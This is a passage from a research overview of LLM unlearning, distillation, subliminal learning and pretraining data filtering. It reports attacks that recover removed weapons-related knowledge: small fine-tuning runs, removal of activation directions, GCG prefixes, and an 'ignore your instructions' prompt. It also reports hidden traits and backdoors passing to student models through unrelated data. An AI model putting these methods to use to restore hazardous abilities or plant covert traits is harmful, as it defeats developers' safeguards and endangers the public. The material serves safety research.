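where r is the answer's probability now divided by its probability under the original model, and β sets how quickly the push fades. With β = 1, an answer that has become 100 times less likely gets only about 2% of the original push.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes the model's activations instead of training directly on its words. It picks a random vector u and trains the model so that any text from the forget set produces activations close to that vector. For each token, it minimises

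L = ‖M(f) − c·u‖² + α‖M(r) − M₀(r)‖²

Here M(f) and M(r) are the activations at one layer for tokens from the forget and retain sets, M₀(r) is the original model's activations for the retain tokens, and c sets the size of the random vector. The first term replaces the model's representation of the forbidden subject with noise, and the second penalises changes to everything else. Later layers receive the noise, so the model often writes gibberish.

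An earlier form of the method, CUT, appears in *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024). It used a less arbitrary vector, the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at" a subject and "You are an expert at" it. The researchers found that they had to update only three layers. The other layers keep their original weights, so the method takes little compute, but this is also a reason to doubt that it erases much.

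### What a score at chance means

Li and colleagues also introduced the usual test of this kind of unlearning, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which uses the test, describes it as 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

Publishing questions about how to build weapons would be dangerous, so experts wrote questions about precursors, components and related subjects. They also held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests the public test is a reasonable proxy.

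CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But that average includes large losses in introductory virology and computer security, subjects a student might reasonably ask about.

A score near 25% shows that the model can't pick the right answers to questions in this format. It may have lost the knowledge, it may still have it but be unable to use it, or it may be broken. In one later experiment, gradient difference lowered a model's biology score to exactly 25%, but its conversation score also fell, from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.3.

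Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge using linear probes on the model's activations, which found the right answers only slightly more often than chance. They also tried GCG, an automated jailbreak method, on one biology and one cybersecurity question. It extracted the answers from the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Li and colleagues took these results as evidence that CUT did more than hide the information. Stronger tests of RMU soon suggested the opposite.

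### Facts that the retraining never mentioned

Retraining a model on the questions it fails may simply teach it the answers. To avoid this, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some facts and tested them on others in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They chose facts that a model can't work out from one another. For instance, learning the years of several battles doesn't help a model work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the model can answer that question after retraining on the battles, the date must already have been in its weights.

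The researchers divided each set of facts into five groups of 157 and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five. They then retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. To check that the retraining didn't itself teach the facts in the fifth group, they gave an ordinary model the same training on invented people's birthdays, which it had never seen. It scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays left out, not much better than guessing.

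They measured the result on the group left out as

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after retraining

The minimum recovery rate of 88% for knowledge from pretraining slightly overstates the attack's success, because it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scores 65%, a rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores about 57% after the attack. Guessing alone would give 25%, and subtracting that from both scores shows that the attack still recovered about 80% of the knowledge.

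Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Deeb and Roger used RMU so aggressively that accuracy fell to 25% even on the material the model was meant to keep, which made it useless. Retraining still brought back much of the material it was meant to forget.

Unlearning worked better on facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. When the researchers taught it the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. This is encouraging for a company that wants to undo its own recent fine-tuning. It also means that tests that implant and then remove invented facts can make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

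A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the knowledge was removed either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also can't show whether a skill such as programming was removed, because practice on one programming problem helps with the next.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used even less retraining in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They took a public copy of Zephyr-7B that had been through RMU and fine-tuned it on 10 biology examples that didn't overlap with the forbidden material. Its WMDP biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

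The researchers also compared RMU with DPO, the ordinary training method, which they used to make the model refuse questions about hazardous biology. The same 10 examples reversed 92% of the drop in score from RMU, 80% from DPO and 66% from NPO, so RMU was easier to undo than plain refusal training. NPO was the hardest of the three to undo, but it lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%.

Another of their attacks left the weights unchanged. At each layer, they calculated the average difference between the activations of the original model and those of the RMU model, then removed that direction from the RMU model's activations as it ran. The score returned to 64.7%. A single direction per layer can't contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions, so the answers must still have been in the weights. This is probably the clearest evidence that RMU hid the knowledge rather than removed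 it.

### How much can a prompt recover?

For a closed product, the important measure is how much of the hidden knowledge prompts can recover. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues compared attacks that use only prompts with tampering attacks, which change the model's activations or weights. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested 65 versions of the model, using five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks.

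The table gives WMDP biology scores for the best version from each of several methods. The last column is a score out of 10 for ordinary conversation.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
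| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers, appears to resist prompt attacks well, but tampering with the model recovered almost all the removed knowledge. All the retraining attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight removal methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

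Some of these attacks trained the model on papers from the forget set, so part of the gain could be new learning. But a gain of 25 points on this test is about 300 more correct answers, and one training step on 64 passages is very unlikely to teach a model that much biology.

Che and colleagues suggest testing even closed models with retraining, a harsher attack than those models will face in use. The better of two kinds of retraining recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. This still held for 60 models when the UK's AI Security Institute tried private attacks that the defenders hadn't seen. A closed model that passes a retraining test is therefore probably also safe from prompt attacks. A model that fails may or may not be safe from them, and nearly all usable models have failed so far.

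A weak result for prompt attacks can also mean that nobody has tried hard enough. Łucki and colleagues modified GCG to stop the model from recognising the forbidden subject. They found a prefix that, when added to the questions, raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%. To find it, they needed the model's weights, which a customer wouldn't have. Such prefixes also let the model hold a conversation again, but its answers to the test questions were often wrong and overconfident, so a high multiple-choice score may overstate how much help an attacker would get.

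### Defences against relearning

TAR, short for tamper attack resistance, trains a model against simulated retraining attacks. In tests by Che and colleagues, only one of nine retraining attacks raised the model's score by more than 10 points. But the model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance had little practical value.

A cheaper approach is to look for weights that still give bad answers after a small change. In simplified form, the developer minimises

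max L_attack(θ + δ) + α × L_retain(θ), over all changes δ smaller than ρ

where L_attack is high when the forbidden knowledge is available, θ stands for the weights and ρ limits the size of the change. Training repeatedly finds roughly the worst small change and makes the model withstand it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that NPO combined with this technique matches TAR's robustness without its expensive training. The protection covers only small changes, though, and an attacker with the weights can keep training until the change is large.

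Other researchers are trying to explain why the knowledge comes back so easily. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a cause, which would mean that harmless training text can undo unlearning if its sentences are structured like the forgotten ones. A clinic that checked its fine-tuning data only for forbidden subjects would miss such text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points instead to minor components of the model's representations, and adopts Deeb and Roger's method of testing on facts left out of the retraining.

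*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) suggests that RMU doesn't become much more durable in larger models, at least up to a billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained four models on data with much of the medical text removed, then applied RMU to make them worse at medicine. They counted how much medical text an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of one trained on the full data. RMU raised the amount by only 34% to 47%. For the largest model, the attacker needed about 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, compared with 100,000 without RMU. Suppressing the subject during pretraining worked far better.

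A developer can also distil an unlearned model into a new one, which may inherit less of the hidden knowledge. In these studies, no method that only adjusted the finished model made it strongly resistant to retraining while keeping it able to converse normally.

### Knowledge that a model can work out again

Even perfect removal might not be enough, because a capable model can regain some of the lost knowledge. A user can paste in a virology paper, or the model can find one if it has web search. The model may also work out a missing step from the general chemistry and biology that the developer wanted to keep. In cybersecurity, much of the information needed is in the target software, which the user can supply.

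Unlearning suits private facts fairly well if they are really removed, because a model can't work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning. Scientific knowledge is much more connected, so a model may be able to work out what was removed from what remains. Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. That was plausible for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the argument is weaker for current models, which are much better at reasoning from documents.

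Still, the user has to supply the right documents, and a novice may not know which papers to look for or which of them are wrong. Unlearning could therefore make the model less useful to a novice even if an expert would hardly notice the difference.

A company with a closed product can also reply that it doesn't need to remove knowledge that customers can't reach by chatting. Deeb and Roger accept that removal may be a stricter standard than safety requires. The reply is a good argument for judging a school chatbot by what pupils can get from it. But the company then has to show that prompts can't recover the knowledge, which is hard to take for granted given Doshi and Stickland's success with simple rephrasing. The argument also fails if the company sells fine-tuning, since a customer with harmless data could undo the unlearning by accident.

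A filter may block access to knowledge better than unlearning does. CyberScoop reported that Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a general description of each weakness. Anthropic's safeguards cut this to 1%. The best reason to add unlearning is that a request that gets past the filter would then reach a model that is worse at answering it.

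Li and colleagues proposed giving the public an unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virologists and security researchers, the unrestricted one. Anthropic later divided access similarly with Fable and Mythos, but used filters to separate them.

### Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. It didn't explain how in the announcement and doesn't appear to have published the method since. It could have used unlearning, left out certain training tasks or changed the rewards.

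The system card compares Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and with the more powerful Mythos Preview. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, both Opus models scored 96% and Mythos Preview 100%. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73%, Opus 4.6 74% and Mythos Preview 83%. In a test on Firefox, Opus 4.7 produced a full exploit in 1.2% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 partly succeeded in 45.2% of attempts, about twice the rate of Opus 4.6.

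So Opus 4.7 was roughly as good at cyberattacks as the model it replaced, even though it was noticeably better at software engineering. Anthropic's efforts may have cancelled out an improvement that would otherwise have come with better programming, or they may have had little effect. To tell which, one would need results from a version trained the same way but without those efforts.

Anthropic didn't rely on the reduction. It released Opus 4.7 with filters that blocked high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals with legitimate uses to apply for access.

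Anthropic described a simpler approach for its next models. Quartz (2026) reported that the company withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5 still found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of cases in one test, close to Mythos 5's 80%, but it turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic called the gap deliberate and attributed the model's gains to broader improvements.

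Opus 5 became nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws without direct training on attacks, though it was still clearly worse at the harder step of exploiting them. This supports the concern that general ability can make up for missing specialist training, although withholding training is different from removing knowledge afterwards. Opus 5 had looser filters than Fable 5. Anthropic gave the next version, Opus 5.5, filters similar to those on Fable 5.1, the first time it had launched an Opus model with that level of protection.

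## What does a distilled model inherit from its teacher?

A distilled model learns from its teacher's outputs, so it may not inherit knowledge that doesn't appear in them. Researchers have used this to make unlearning much harder to reverse. But outputs can also pass on traits that aren't visible in their content. In some experiments, a student trained on lists of numbers its teacher generated picked up the teacher's preferences, and even harmful tendencies. With sampled text, this transfer works best when both models started from the same weights.

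### Copying words or copying probabilities

When a student trains on text sampled from its teacher, it sees only the token that the teacher happened to pick at each position.

A developer with full access to the teacher can use more information. Before writing a token, a model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which for the small Pythia models discussed below means 50,304 of them. The student can learn to match all these probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

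D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, and the result is zero when the two are equal for every token. Training on the teacher's sampled text minimises the same quantity on average, but it takes more text because each position provides only one token instead of the teacher's probabilities for all of them.

Some developers swap p and q in the formula above. Suppose the teacher gives an insult a 1% chance, the student gives it 20%, and both give the rest to a harmless word. The original formula gives 0.18 and the swapped one gives 0.43. The swapped formula pushes harder against text that the student tends to write and the teacher doesn't, which is useful for a restricted version. Developers often combine it with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities.

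Distillation lies between adapting a flagship and training a separate model, because even a student that starts from random weights learns from the flagship's outputs.

A company can also distil a restriction that it first wrote as a prompt. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher was a model instructed to withhold knowledge about Harry Potter. Telling it to ignore its instructions raised its score on the forbidden questions from 4.5 to 37.6, close to the unrestricted model's 40.6. The same attack raised the distilled student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. Distillation made the restriction harder to override with a prompt, but this result doesn't show that the knowledge was removed from the student's weights.

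### Unlearning first and distilling afterwards

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed that two models can behave almost identically and still contain different knowledge. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities in both languages until the difference was close to zero.

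When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster than the English-only one. A third model, trained from random weights to match the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. So the bilingual model's weights still held knowledge of Korean that its behaviour didn't show, whereas the third model had never acquired that knowledge.

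A developer who needs unlearning doesn't have a clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also tested distillation from an imperfect teacher. They used standard methods to make the bilingual model unlearn Korean, then distilled it into a randomly initialized student of the same size. The student relearned Korean far more slowly than its teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model pretrained on filtered data.

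Removing multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract gave similar results, but the quality of the teacher mattered. After RMU, the teacher was 62% accurate on addition and subtraction and 6.8% accurate on multiplication and division. Its student was less resistant to relearning than one whose teacher scored 80% and 1.3% on the same tasks.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. The student starts from

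θ = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model to replace. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from scratch. Larger values of α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of filtered pretraining with 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

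The compute saving may be smaller than Lee and colleagues' count of training steps suggests, because each distillation step also requires running the teacher. With a teacher of the same size, this adds about a third to the compute, so 60–80% of the steps would take roughly 80–107% as much compute as filtered pretraining. The comparison is much more favourable for a company that already plans to distil its flagship into a smaller model, because applying unlearning to the teacher first adds little compute.

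The evidence from a real model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tried to restore its knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity in seven ways. UNDO slowed relearning throughout, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect that they distilled on too little text, equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. This explanation is plausible but needs testing.

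An unlearned teacher's probabilities may also leak what it was supposed to forget. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows that, for simple classifiers, a student given enough of the teacher's outputs can work out the teacher's weights and so recover memorised data it has never seen. But language models have far more weights to work out, and Lee's students relearned the forgotten material too slowly to have absorbed much of it. A developer should still run a relearning test on the finished student.

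### Borrowing a safer teacher

A company could instead choose a teacher that was safer from the start. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, a small model pretrained on text that its developers had rewritten to be safer. They distilled it into SmolLM2-1.7B, which had ordinary pretraining, while also training the student on general conversations.

After harmless fine-tuning on maths, the student complied with 5.2% of harmful requests, compared with 14.2% for the same model with ordinary safety training. It also averaged 48.2% on general tests, compared with its teacher's 27.4%. The lasting safety benefit required on-policy training, in which the student learns from its own text. A student that learned from the teacher's text instead complied with 15.5% of harmful requests after the maths training. The on-policy student's advantage also disappeared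 when at least a fifth of the later fine-tuning data was harmful.

Shang and colleagues then tried to transfer ignorance of hazardous biology from a teacher that had never seen it in pretraining to a student, Zephyr-7B, that had. After maths training, the student's biology score rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while the score of a version that had been through RMU rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. The method therefore gives useful protection against accidental relearning. But the student kept its own pretrained weights, like the bilingual model in the Korean experiment, so deliberate retraining on biology might well bring the knowledge back.

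### A love of cats in a list of numbers

Distillation can also have a less welcome effect called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from its teacher through data that has no apparent connection with that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and Nature published their work in 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt describing it as obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They remove any reply that mentions the trait and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

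Researchers have also produced the effect with computer code and written-out reasoning. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that students can acquire violent tendencies from data with no reference to violence. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students can also acquire backdoors (hidden triggers for a behaviour) and some abilities in the same way.

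A trait may also change slightly as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports tests of 30 favourite colours in Qwen2.5-7B. A teacher's preference for one colour also made the student more likely to favour similar colours, and this increase was sometimes larger than the one for the teacher's own favourite. Testing a student only for its teacher's exact fault could therefore miss a closely related one.

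Suppose a flagship became too flattering during fine-tuning. To remove the flaw, the company could return to the pretrained base model, which doesn't have it, and train that model for schools on maths lessons written by the flagship. The experiments suggest that some of the flattery could come back even if staff read every lesson and found none.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher share their starting weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's (as explained in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, 2026).

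A simplified version of the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's weights moved a small distance Δ_T from the shared start when it acquired the trait. Its output on some input then changed by about JΔ_T, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by

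Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To check whether the two changes point in the same general direction, we take their dot product:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. It moves the student closer whenever the trait has changed the teacher's output at all, even if that output is a list of numbers. If the models started from different weights, their outputs also differ for many other reasons, and the argument no longer works.

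The theorem covers a single training step and doesn't give the size of the effect. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied longer training in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher, but it saw only images of random noise and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs.

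The student still read digits correctly 55% of the time, when guessing would give about 10%. Its training steps pointed only very slightly towards better reading, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. These small effects added up, and when Kitkana and Arora removed them from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

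### When the weights are different

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that transfer can happen between models with independent starting weights. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between such models, which suggested that a shared start might be necessary. Tang and colleagues used Pythia and OLMo, families of small open models that include versions with different starting weights or pretraining data. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from an ordinary model.

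| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
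| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal, compared with its matched control. Even the 19% is well above chance, which rarely produced more than about 2%. Transfer also occurred between Pythia models of different sizes.

Different starting weights give substantial but incomplete protection for sampled text. A typical gain of 0.8 points would hardly matter in a product, but the largest gain in that group was 61.1 points. Many of the strongest transfers between Pythia models also needed so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language, which a company would try to avoid.

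Different weights gave much less protection when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. In the main on-policy tests, every student moved towards the teacher's favourite animal, and the preference did not transfer consistently better in pairs from the same model. In a wider test with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

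This happens partly because a teacher that prefers bears also gives bear-related words a higher probability in unrelated text. Such words were among its ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as in the original model. The student copies those probabilities even though the word "bear" never appears in its training text, so filtering the text can't help. When Tang and colleagues trained on the teacher's ten most likely tokens but excluded 43 animal-name tokens, transfer dropped sharply.

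A company that wants to avoid hidden traits should therefore train the student on sampled text and choose one that was pretrained separately from the teacher. Even that may not work for a general chatbot. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, as a chatbot's training data normally does.

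### How numbers can carry a preference

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on activations. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the model is writing about. Researchers can add the average shift, called a steering vector, to the activations instead of using the prompt.

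When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a student on the teacher's numbers, the student's activations shifted in a direction similar to the teacher's. Removing the shift from the teacher, while keeping its prompt, stopped nearly all of the transfer. Reversing the shift in the trained student removed over half of the preference. The explanation also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested, the steering vector couldn't change the model's favourite animal, and those preferences didn't transfer to the student either.

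This is good evidence about chat models that share their weights, but it doesn't cover every case. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning needs LoRA and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and that it doesn't pass between different models. Tang and colleagues found that it also occurs with full fine-tuning, with a plain optimiser and between different models. The models Tang and colleagues used were much smaller and had no chat training, so both groups may be right about the models they tested.

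The signal in the numbers can also be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. The random numbers retained 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. In November, Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher at all. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, they trained models on random numbers but skipped selected ones, which was enough to change a model's stated favourite animal. The most effective numbers differed between models, even when the models differed only in starting weights or data order. The link between a number and an animal thus seems to arise by chance during each model's training, which helps explain why transfer is so much stronger between models with a shared start.

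### Reducing unwanted transfer

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose "liminal training", which keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training. The student minimises

L = L_answers + λ(t) × D(original ‖ student)

where D is the KL divergence between the student's original probabilities and its current ones. The weight λ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

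Across five models with up to 8 billion parameters, liminal training cut the average rise in the animal preference from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points when the data was numbers. With written solutions to maths problems, it cut the rise from 3.3 to 0.9 points. Maths accuracy still improved by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 under ordinary training. Rewording the prompts or freezing some layers worked less consistently.

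Kitkana and Arora got a much worse result when they tried liminal training on their digit network. The student still reached 49% accuracy, compared with 55% without liminal training, because it picked up the trait faster once the penalty faded. A digit network is very different from a chatbot, but the result is a reason to measure the trait at the end of training and not only while the penalty is strong.

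Often a company won't know which trait to measure. Egan and colleagues developed a method, STIFLE, that looks for an unknown one. They have the teacher produce several datasets on different tasks and fine-tune the same base model separately on each. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes needed for the tasks should vary. The method estimates the trait's direction as

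u ∝ S⁻¹ × (average change in the weights)

where S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. In a simplified example with three datasets, suppose the trait changes one weight by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a useful skill changes another by 2, 6 and 10. The skill has the larger average, but dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill.

The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction to see what the model starts talking about, and subtract it if the result is unwelcome. In Qwen2.5-7B, this method revealed hidden animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no effect on task performance. But STIFLE always returns some direction, and the proof that it finds the trait assumes that the tasks don't depend on the trait. A school chatbot's habit of giving away answers, for example, might be hard to separate from its ability to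 solve the problems.

### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The best-studied distilled models come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models distilled from it. It made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 went through safety training with 106,000 labelled prompts, but that no such training is documented for the distilled models. DeepSeek designed the distilled models to be cheaper to run, not to be restricted for a particular audience, so they show what can happen to safety when a developer gives it little attention.

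*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the largest distilled model with R1 and with Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek made it from. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled model | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad safety policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
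| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The distilled model did worse than Llama on all four tests. On two of them it also did worse than R1, so copying R1's behaviour can't be the full explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning damaged Llama's existing safety training, as fine-tuning on harmless data has done in other studies. However, the distilled model beat Llama by 11 percentage points on requests for hateful or toxic content.

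*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models and ranked the R1 distillations among the three most vulnerable of 13 model families. It also found that the distilled models were consistently less safe than the models they came from.

Results in Chinese are more mixed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six distilled models in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. Four were worse than their counterparts at identifying risky content; the largest drop was from 91.6% to 81.9%. The other two improved, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which rose from 69.2% to 76.5%, perhaps because it learned more Chinese from R1's samples. When the researchers asked risky questions directly, the rate of harmful answers fell for four models and rose by less than 1.5 percentage points for the other two.

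Some of these comparisons may not use the model that the distillation started from. Zhang and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* identifies its starting point as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which lacks the extra instruction training. Distillation may therefore appear to have removed some safety training that the starting model never had.

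*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training three small models to copy a teacher's refusals made them easier to jailbreak. Two of the three became safer than before when trained only on simple refusals, so the choice of examples caused at least part of the problem. All three still became worse at maths.

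Separate safety training seems more promising. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its six distillations on about 50,000 examples, some about safety and others showing step-by-step reasoning. This raised their accuracy at identifying risky content by an average of 10.7 percentage points without significantly weakening their reasoning. The source of the examples may matter, since *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training an R1 distillation on answers from Qwen3-8B made it 25.3% safer but noticeably worse at reasoning.

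## Is it better to leave material out of pretraining?

For facts, it is better to leave material out of pretraining than to restrict the model afterwards. A model that never read about a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for retraining to uncover, and several studies have found filtered models harder to retrain than models restricted afterwards. But the developer has to choose the subject before the most expensive stage of training, the filter makes mistakes, and a capable model can still use a document that someone pastes into the conversation. Filtering also does little to limit general skills such as programming, which a model learns from a huge range of text.

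### Sorting 400 million documents

A pretraining corpus is far too large for people to read, so software has to sort it, using little computation per document. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a system to filter out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject. A simple text search then checked 410 million web documents for these terms. About 91.6% of the documents contained so few of the terms that they stayed in the corpus without further checks.

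The researchers could delete the remaining documents or pass them to a small classifier they had trained on about 200,000 labelled examples. Many of the examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same content in other formats. The whole process added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

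Two numbers describe a filter's mistakes:

recall = hazardous documents removed / all hazardous documents

precision = hazardous documents removed / all documents removed

In a test that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it removed were hazardous (its precision). Its terms include "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so it could easily remove a news report about vaccines. The classifier can be much more selective. With its threshold at 50%, it removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone, though a higher threshold also lets more hazardous text through.

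Filtering pretraining data by whole document is imprecise. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that only about 23% of the educational web pages in their corpus contained no medical tokens. In the documents that their classifier labelled as medical, only half the tokens were medical. A developer who filters by document therefore has to discard a lot of harmless text or leave many fragments of the unwanted material behind. Models can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did when it picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

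### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test used in unlearning research, and found that shortcuts could answer many of the questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and three language models each got about a third of the questions right when shown only the answer options.

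The researchers removed those questions from the multiple-choice test. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options together and has to give the right answer a higher probability than each wrong one. Guessing scores about 25% on either version.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Harder version | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
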